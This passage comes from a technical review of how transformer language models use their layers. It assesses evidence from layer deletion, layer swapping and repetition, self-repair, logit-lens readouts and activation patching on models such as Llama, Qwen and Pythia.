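| Interchange | 2.5% (17) | 10.2% | 9.2% (25) | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 11.2% (32) | 48.1% | 9.2% (11) | 39.1% |
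| CKA | 9.6% (7) | 24.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Random control | 6.6% (10) | 17.2% | 20.2% (3) | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, interchange led to much better deletions than replacement or CKA, both of which did worse than the random control. Block Influence also selected layer 17, so a similarity score can lead to the best choice. The 10.2% for three layers comes from a variant that restricts deletions to one region of easily exchanged layers. A variant that spreads them out gave 15.3%, close to the random control.

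On Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement and interchange tests selected entirely different layers, 9 to 11 and 24 to 26 respectively, but removing either set raised perplexity by about 40%. Removing the randomly chosen control layers, 14, 19 and 22, raised it by about the same amount. A method that directly tests the effect of each deletion selected layers 10, 11 and 25, and removing those raised perplexity by only 28.3%.

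The layers that found the country and the tense were completely independent, but the model needed both, so independence alone doesn't make a layer safe to delete. Garcia argues that if two layers can change places, their contributions are roughly independent, and deleting the weaker one should therefore do limited damage. Garcia accepts that the link between interchange and safe deletion rests on experiments rather than proof, and the Llama results show that this link can be weak.

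Across pairs of neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, replacement scores predicted the damage from deletion better overall than interchange scores did, even though replacement's top choice was a poor one. The rank correlation with the damage was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange. For single layers, it was about 0.35 for both Block Influence and CKA. These correlations are rough because the damage was measured on only ten text samples.

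Training seems to increase the effect of replacing one layer with another more than the effect of interchanging the two. In Pythia-1.4B, replacement divergence exceeded interchange divergence by an average of 0.03 before training and 0.40 afterwards. A plausible explanation is that training gives layers different functions. Interchange keeps both functions, whereas replacement loses one and runs the other twice.

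Merging two layers by averaging their weights can damage a model even when the layers can replace each other. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium were the model's most replaceable pair, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but merging them raised it by 677%. Networks can compute nearly the same function with quite different weights, and the average of those weights may not compute a similar function.

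### Reordering, parallel running and repetition

In an early study combining several of these operations, *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel without retraining. The middle layers were surprisingly uniform, while the first and last layers differed from them. Here too the result depended on the task, as all three operations reduced performance less on some kinds of problem than on others.

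Running layers in parallel can speed up generation because the model takes fewer sequential steps. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) does this with pairs of neighbouring layers. This cut sequential steps by 21% in Llama-2-7B, equivalent to running about seven pairs in parallel, and by 18% in Llama-3.2-3B. Generation was up to 1.29 and 1.22 times as fast, respectively, and the paper reports that performance remained strong without retraining.

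The paper calls the number of sequential steps the effective depth, which is unrelated to the measure of the same name that Gahtan and colleagues calculate from CKA. All the weights stay in memory and every layer still adds an update. The result is evidence that some layers do not need their neighbour's latest output, but it does not show whether the model needs the layers themselves.

Repeating layers gives a different kind of evidence. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026), a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, describes a model that reached first place on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Ng made it from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B by running seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights. According to his follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he found these layers using difficult mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Neither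 was one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so he is less likely to have simply picked the layers that happened to do best on those benchmarks.

In a forum post, dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng's account under his user name, claims improvements on all the leaderboard's benchmarks. The model card, *RYS XLarge*, shows improvements on five of the six:

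| Benchmark | Change |
|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | +17.72% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | +8.16% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.58% |
| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | +2.51% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | +0.31% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −2.05% |
| Average | +2.61% |

These seem to be relative changes, because the six values average 4.87%, not 2.61%. If so, the gain in points was smaller than these percentages.

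Ng found that repeating a single layer had no effect and that repeating too many made the model worse. He infers that training creates circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole. He may be right, but the gains from repeating a block could also come from giving the model more computation at a depth where its layers can use their own output as input. Inside a bright square, the states are alike, so a second pass starts from a fairly familiar input. If that second pass improves the model, that is evidence that the layers are not useless, because repeating useless layers should have no effect.

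Later results are mixed. The model card for *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, a newer model that runs four layers twice, reports a gain of 11.76 points on a small reasoning test, which two more correct answers out of 17 would produce. On 1,006 function-calling problems, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant, and mathematics scores fell. In the peer-reviewed paper *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found that repeating the first attention sublayers once or twice often improved performance. This supports the idea that repetition can help, but not Ng's claim about circuits in the middle of the network.

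### Are similarity scores good enough?

One can reasonably reply that similarity scores are quick to compute and often choose acceptable layers. Hinostroza and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence. On one GPU, choosing a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers took an average of 8.6 minutes by cosine similarity and 4.6 hours by accuracy. Cosine similarity scores all layers in a single pass through the sample texts, while the accuracy method reruns the texts with each layer removed in turn.

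Choosing layers by accuracy, the slower method, produced better models when the sample resembled the final tests. With a mixture of training questions from eight benchmarks as the sample, this method lowered mean accuracy on those benchmarks from 70.0% to 65.0%, while choosing by cosine similarity lowered it to 60.1% and choosing by perplexity to 47.1%. With web text from C4 as the sample, the accuracy method gave only 50.2%, whereas cosine similarity gave about 60% whatever the sample. Someone who does not know how people will use the model might therefore do better with cosine similarity.

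Healing makes the choice matter even less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score, models without a quarter of their layers scored 60.5 after healing when the choice was by accuracy and 59.6 when it was by cosine similarity. Choosing layers at random was competitive. At half the layers, the scores were 42.2, 31.2 and 20.5, so the method mattered again for heavier pruning. (They picked the best training epoch using the test set, which may make all these scores slightly too high.)

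A similarity score is usually good enough for moderate compression followed by healing. But if removing random layers works almost as well, this success is not evidence that the layers selected by the score were doing nothing. The same caution applies to the similarity method of Gromov and colleagues, because their simpler rule of deleting the layers just before the last one performed nearly as well after healing.

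Similarity predicted the damage from deletion far better in the VGGT models than in OLMo, perhaps partly because Zhang and colleagues scored whole runs of layers, while Hinostroza and colleagues scored single layers.

Even results for the same measure on the same language model can conflict. Garcia reports that deleting the three layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the lowest Block Influence raised perplexity from 8.3 to 49.0. When Gahtan and colleagues skipped four layers chosen by the same measure, perplexity only about doubled. Garcia deleted layers 2, 3 and 5, and Block Influence does not usually select such early layers, so the calculation or the sample text probably differed. His result is therefore weak evidence that the measure fails on this model.

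### Does redundancy belong to a layer?

Kim and colleagues contrast a structural view, in which redundancy is a fixed property of a layer, with a functional view, in which it depends on how researchers evaluate the model. The deletion results favour the functional view. We can make the dependence explicit by writing S for the set of layers still present and T for a test on which higher scores are better:

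loss from deleting layer i = T(S) − T(S without i)

This loss can vary greatly with the test, as it did between BoolQ and HellaSwag for the same shortened Qwen3-8B. It can also vary greatly with S, as when layer 3 became harmful after layers 1 and 2 were removed. A layer is therefore removable only relative to a test and to the other layers present. Removability doesn't establish whether a layer can be replaced or reordered, because those operations change the network in other ways.

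The choice of layers still isn't arbitrary. The trained weights determine how large the loss is for each test and each set of layers, and some layers matter on nearly every test. In GPT-2-Medium, deleting layer 5 left 96.6% of the average accuracy on six benchmarks, while deleting the first layer left 62.5%. Showing that a layer is necessary is much easier than showing that it is redundant, because a single test that fails without it is enough. Showing that a layer is redundant in itself would require the loss to stay near zero on every test, whichever other layers are missing. The two layers in the shared-feature example would fail that standard, even though either one can be removed alone without loss.

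## What removable layers imply about where computation happens

If Llama-2-70B keeps most of its MMLU score without nearly half of its layers, the remaining layers would seem to hold the knowledge needed for MMLU. Gromov and colleagues suggest as one possibility that early layers are critical for storing knowledge. This may be true, but deletion experiments are weak evidence for it because they show what a damaged model can do, and the intact model may do it differently.

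### From a stable score to a location

The argument from removal to location has four steps:

1. Researchers delete a layer, and the model's score on a test stays about the same.
2. The shortened model can therefore still do what the test measures.
3. The intact model therefore did not need the layer for this.
4. The intact model therefore does this work in other layers, which also store whatever knowledge it requires.

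A coarse score can hide the loss of an ability. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each shortened model on MMLU in three ways. Two methods used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, and under both, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and later layers also hurt performance substantially. The questions were the same each time, so the scoring method alone could change where a researcher located the ability to answer them.

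Healing makes it harder to tell what the intact model needed, because training can change where in a network an answer forms. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 short stories about family relationships. Training all the weights made the answer readable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models, but destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. Training only small corrections to the attention weights left the answer readable at about the same depth as before. Gromov and colleagues also trained small corrections when healing their models, so they may not have changed much where answers form, but this needs checking.

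Even if a model can do without a layer and needs no healing, the intact model may still use that layer. For example, if two layers both detect French text, the model may use both but need only one. Nor does a drop in scores after a layer is deleted show that the layer performs the computation being tested. Deleting a layer may ruin every score because all later layers depend on its output, just as cutting a radio's power cable stops the music even though the cable doesn't produce it.

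### Self-repair

Later layers can also behave differently when an earlier one is missing, which can partly offset the damage. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found such self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a language model recalls facts. When they knocked out one attention sublayer, another increased its effect on the answer. They ask which of the two is responsible for the answer. To locate computation in the intact model, we should credit the sublayer that produces the answer there, but a deletion test also reflects how the other responds to the deletion.

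Comparing two quantities helps to separate these. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the correct token's score, with all other components held fixed. Its total effect is how far that score falls when someone deletes the component and lets the later layers recompute. Then

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the correct token's score, and a late MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.5. If the head is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts 1.5, so the score falls by 2.5 instead of 4. The difference of 1.5 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

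Both kinds of response occur in a well-studied circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers removed the heads that supply the name, a backup head became active, providing a duplicate pathway. Heads that normally suppress the name also weakened, but they are not a duplicate pathway.

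In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads on a much wider range of text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect, noisy and varied in size between heads. Part of the self-repair came from normalisation. If removing a head's output shortens the final state from length 10 to length 9, normalisation enlarges what remains by 11%.

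Only layers after a deleted layer can compensate for its loss, so self-repair is a stronger objection to conclusions about early and middle layers than to conclusions about the last ones. When Gromov and colleagues delete a long run of layers just before the last layer, only that layer and the final normalisation can compensate, so self-repair probably explains little of why the MMLU score holds up.

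### Is knowledge early and reasoning late?

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on early layers, while reasoning depends heavily on deeper ones. The table shows where deleting a layer reduced accuracy the most, and the largest drops they report.

| Test | Model | Scoring | Most damaging deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early layers, up to 30 points |
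| Retrieving a value by its key | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | First few layers, up to 80 points |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early layers, up to 6 points, with smaller losses into the middle |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35, more than 50 points at worst |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Written answer | Early and middle layers, 60 points or more |

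The main problem is that the task and the scoring method change together. The knowledge and retrieval tests score the model's probabilities, while GSM8K requires a written answer. The MMLU comparison shows that requiring a written answer makes later layers matter more even when the task stays the same. MathQA partly separates the two because it tests mathematics but scores probabilities, and its results give no sign that late layers are especially important.

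The GSM8K results don't clearly show that reasoning happens in late layers either. For Llama-3.1-8B, Song and colleagues write that reasoning depends on representations formed in the early and middle layers, which later layers help to stabilise. In Qwen3-8B, layer 6 is early and layer 35 is last. The last layer often matters whatever the task, because it prepares the output. Removing certain single heads from layer 35 lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, and Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads. That name would be better supported if the same heads mattered less when the model writes text that needs no reasoning.

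They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They replaced the reasoning version's layers, one after another, with the original's. Accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached the original model's level. Replacing only one layer's attention output matrix at a time lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points, and the losses were again in the early and middle layers. The large early drop may partly reflect a mismatch between layers from different models. Even so, these experiments don't support the idea that the improvement in reasoning was mainly in the late layers.

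Deleting layer 8 or 10 of the older LLaMA-1 7B also noticeably reduced retrieval accuracy, so retrieval isn't confined to the first layers in every model. The evidence better supports the finding that a layer's importance varies with the task, scoring method and model.

### Do later layers only refine the next token?

Csordás and colleagues propose that the first half of a model gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token. They base this on measurements inside the model rather than on benchmark scores. They mainly study Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of the results come from ten GSM8K problems.

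The ratio of the length of each layer's update to the length of the state the layer receives was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. Growth in the state's length alone would make the ratio fall gradually, so it can't explain a sudden drop.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each update and the state. They interpret a value of zero as writing something new, a negative value as erasing existing features, and a positive value as strengthening them. The cosine started near zero, was mostly positive for a few layers, and was then mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it abruptly became positive. They acknowledge that this interpretation is limited because a model may store many features in overlapping directions. An update that strengthens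 one feature can then also write a new one, and the cosine would not show it.

To find out which layers depend on which, they skipped a layer s and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

effect of s on l = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the update of layer l in the intact model, and ū(l) is its update when layer s is skipped. The reported value is the largest over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later updates considerably, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect. The late layers seem to work largely independently of one another, which would help explain why models often tolerate running neighbouring layers in parallel.

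A second version of the test skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected the computation for those later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Late layers therefore seem to write little that later tokens use.

The paper's body and appendix report that, for the token the model is about to predict, layers in the second half were about as important as those in the first. The second-half layers had a much smaller effect only on predictions at later positions. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it describes their effect on "output predictions" as much smaller, without separating the two cases.

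This finding is consistent with many late layers being removable on MMLU. Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect on any token, so a layer could score highly if it had a large effect on one token and little effect on the rest. Their measure also counts changes in probability that leave the top choice the same and so don't affect an MMLU score.

The small effect on later tokens also depends on keeping the text fixed. During generation, deleting late layers could still ruin a long GSM8K solution by changing which tokens the model produces, even if the computation at later tokens never uses those layers' outputs from earlier tokens.

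Further evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads out a prediction partway through a model by applying the final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers. Csordás and colleagues compared these early predictions with the final one, using KL divergence and the overlap between their five most probable tokens. The early predictions began to approach the final one near the middle of the model, at about the depth where the updates became smaller and their cosine changed sign. However, an early readout can be poor even when the state contains the answer, because the answer may be in a form that can't be decoded with the output matrix.

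The Qwen3 models fit the account less well. The 8B and 14B versions show the same pattern, but less strongly. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers seem to work independently until about layer 40, and a single layer then gathers much of the information from earlier tokens. Late layers in that model also have little effect on future predictions, but the model combines most of the information later than Llama does.

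#### Harder problems did not use more depth

If a model solved a problem step by step across its layers, each step would need the previous step's result, so later steps would have to happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state, which removes the information specific to that token. In arithmetic problems, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layers of Llama, and none mattered much after that. Tokens needed for later steps did not stay important for longer than the others.

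They also summarised each problem with a depth score:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of layer l on later tokens. The score is the average layer number weighted by this effect, so it rises if later layers matter more. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each difficulty level had 20 examples.

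These results are evidence against the idea that models use extra layers whenever a problem has more steps. They are weaker evidence that models do no composition at all, because a model could solve a familiar two-step problem with one learned circuit that always occupies the same layers.

### Guessing, then refining

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe the whole network as making an early guess and then refining it. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a trained linear correction to each layer's state. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction at the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. About 80% of these common-token predictions had changed by the final layer.

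The early predictions may not be the model's own guesses. A probe trained to match the final prediction does best by favouring common tokens when it has little information about the text. Gupta and colleagues tested for bias by training a probe with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, but that token still dominated the early predictions. This is good evidence that early states contain little usable information about the next token, but it doesn't show that later layers use these predictions as a starting point.

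The depth at which a prediction settles also varies with the token. On average, articles such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives did so close to layer 20. Both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B have 32 layers. When Pythia answered a factual question with three tokens, the first emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. These differences could reflect how predictable a token is from the preceding words, rather than how many reasoning steps it requires. For example, "City" is much easier to predict once the text contains "New York".

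Gupta and colleagues also tested their account by activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. They took the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. So by some middle depth, the state had largely fixed the kind of answer the model would give.

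The work left to the later layers has been described as reasoning between the options. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion experiments, in which models kept their MMLU scores without many late layers. The middle state may already contain the information that decides between the options, with the later layers mainly making it readable to the output stage. The changing ranks of the four letters are consistent with both explanations.

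### The same computation over more layers

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B and measured how well it predicted the larger model's states:

error = ‖x₁₄ − W x₁.₅‖ / ‖x₁₄‖

Here x₁.₅ and x₁₄ are the two models' states, and W is the linear map. The best matches lay along a diagonal, so a layer halfway through one model best matched a layer about halfway through the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

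The experiment covers a single pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. A diagonal also shows only which layers match best, so it could appear even if the larger model computed additional features that no layer of the smaller one predicts. Both models have to start from tokens and end by predicting the next one, so their first and last layers are likely to correspond somewhat, whatever the layers in between do.

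Wolfram and Schein (2025) provide much broader evidence in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar states, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers had in common. By chance, two layers would share about 0.5% of them.

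Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of one text's ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 agreed on six, but Llama's own layers 10 and 30 had none in common. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths matched better than layers at different depths, and the differences were statistically significant.

Some of this agreement may come from superficial features. The layers at the earlier depth agreed on seven texts, many of which ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters instead, the diagonal disappeared, and the early and late layers of different models all resembled one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters. The correspondence between models therefore depends on the text. It is also a similarity between states, and two models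 could produce similar states by different computations.

Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that extra depth expands some parts of a model more than others. When they compared Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model matched only a few of the smaller. They suggest that all models need a similar number of layers to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract and optional work. That would help explain why middle layers are easier to remove, though nobody has shown that the removable layers are the same ones that match only a few layers in the smaller model.

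Spreading a computation over more layers need not be wasteful. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth strongly predicted performance even after they controlled for width. Smaller steps may produce a better result even if they do the same kind of computation as larger ones.

### Stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that models go through four stages. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. According to the published version, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. The middle layers were much more robust to these changes than the early and final layers.

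| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines tokens with their local context | High sensitivity to deleting early layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on the wider context | Probes improve, but the next-token prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
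| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Good causal evidence supports part of the first stage. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to study how Llama-2-7B assembles English words that its vocabulary splits into several tokens. They traced the process to layer 1, where attention brings information from the earlier pieces of the word and the MLP combines it with the last piece. Deleting such a layer would harm almost any task that uses words, even if the layer stored none of the knowledge the task tests.

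The boundaries between the later stages are less certain. Lad and colleagues found that attention to the five preceding tokens gradually decreases with depth. Csordás and colleagues point out that the model could still be gathering context, but from further back. A gradual decrease also fits poorly with sharply separate stages.

Curth and colleagues found that the final stage doesn't always sharpen the prediction. In most of the models they tested, the prediction became more concentrated in the later layers and then spread out again near the end. Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer for up to half of the hardest family stories at intermediate layers, but for only about a tenth at the output, where its top choice was often a blank line of underscores. The researchers suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model. Removing noisy features could still be part of what the final layers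 do.

### Depth held in reserve

The evidence is mixed on whether layers that are unnecessary for easy questions become necessary for hard ones. In addition to the results from Csordás and colleagues, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that models used about the same share of their depth whatever the difficulty of the task. The share was also no higher in larger models or in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

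Curth and colleagues tested the idea with more control over difficulty, using stories that chain together two to ten family relationships and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to compute it without writing intermediate steps.

Logit-lens readings of the answer showed that in several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Larger models may show it because they need fewer layers for easier problems, but it could also reflect confidence. If a model favours the right answer only slightly, it may take more layers before that answer ranks first, even when the computation goes through the same steps.

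Curth and colleagues therefore also traced how information moved between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then copied the original state at one token and layer into the changed run. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

Here d is the score for the original answer minus the score for the new one. Recovery is 1 if the patch fully restores the original preference, and negative values count as 0. If patching the changed word no longer helps after some layer, that word's information has already moved elsewhere.

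In longer stories, the information usually moved at an earlier layer, which Curth and colleagues interpret as the model using more layers to combine information. In their simplest stories, which contained only brothers and sisters, the information also tended to reach the final token at an earlier layer, so part of the process may have shifted towards the input without getting longer. In stories with more varied relationships, the information did not reach the final token earlier.

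The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning on the task. Fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models reached the answer in later layers for longer stories and used much more of the network to combine information. They also failed on stories longer than those they were trained on, perhaps because they had already used all their depth. Models with small corrections to attention handled the longer stories well, but the depth at which their answers became readable hardly varied with difficulty.

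Training from scratch can also lead a model to use more depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic and found that the models used later layers for later steps of a problem. The models used more of their depth to process the answer when they were not also trained to predict the questions. With this change, accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems rose from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for a model that reuses the same layers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems made little difference.

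The conflicting results from pretrained models may come partly from how researchers measured depth. Curth and colleagues suggest that earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect small changes. Their evidence concerns one narrow task, and the differences in pretrained models are modest. These results support the view that models adjust their use of depth somewhat to difficulty, but not that many layers are idle on easy questions.

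### Which accounts fit together?

Most of these accounts are compatible. The first half of the network could handle detokenization and feature engineering, and the last two stages could refine the next token. A deeper model could go through the same stages with more layers in the middle, and a harder problem could shift some of the work by a few layers. Refinement would still begin at different depths in different models. It begins near the middle in Llama 3.1 70B, but in the family stories, the answer became readable only about two-thirds of the way through most models.

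The claim that reasoning happens late conflicts more directly with the refinement account, and the tests by Csordás and colleagues favour refinement. If late layers computed intermediate results that the model reused, skipping them at earlier tokens should disrupt computation at later ones. On GSM8K, skipping them this way had little effect in Qwen3-8B, the same model in which Song and colleagues found late layers essential for written solutions. Late layers can be essential for writing each token correctly without doing the reasoning that connects the steps.

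Strict versions of the fixed-depth and adaptive accounts can't both be true of the same model and task. But a model could use most of its layers the same way for every input and still reach its answer a few layers sooner on easy inputs.

### What a bright square adds

A similarity map can help identify where to run a causal test, but it can't show whether the layers there refine a prediction, duplicate computation or do very little. If a layer's update is a fifth as long as the hidden state, it rotates the state by about 11 degrees when the two are perpendicular, but not at all when they point the same way. Layers that mainly strengthen existing features would therefore look similar on a cosine map, whether or not those features determine the next token.

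In Llama 3.1 70B, neighbouring states had very high cosine similarity throughout the network, even though the updates changed sharply near the middle, so the similarity map could fail to show this boundary. Bright squares on the map may also cross it. Ding and colleagues found a bright patch among the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, while Csordás and colleagues found that relative update size drops near the middle of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

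High average similarity can also hide changes in how a model groups particular texts. The effective depth that Gahtan and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B implies an average CKA of about 0.68 across the map, yet in Wolfram and Schein's example, layers 10 and 30 shared no nearest neighbours for one text. This is only an illustration, but it shows that even a bright square in the map doesn't identify which distinctions between inputs have changed.

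### Features in a removable layer

Suppose a probe can detect from the state after layer 25 whether a text is about medicine, and deleting layer 25 has no effect on MMLU. The feature the probe detects may still be important to the model, since an earlier layer could have written it to the residual stream, which then carried it through layer 25 unchanged. To find out whether layer 25 contributes, a researcher should examine the layer's update instead of the accumulated state.

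If the update does contain the feature, the next step is to find out whether later layers use it. Csordás and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence by subtracting one layer's update from the input of a later layer without letting the change spread through the rest of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found a small number of strong connections, some between layers that were far apart. Subtracting only the part of the update that carries the medical feature in the same way would be more informative than deleting the whole layer.

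A feature can also affect the output without any later layer using it, because the final state includes every update. The interpreter should therefore also measure next-token probabilities on medical texts where the feature is active. Comparing the direct and total effects would then show whether other components had compensated for the removal. If removing the feature changed neither the later updates nor the probabilities, that would be reasonable evidence that the model does not use the layer's contribution on those texts.
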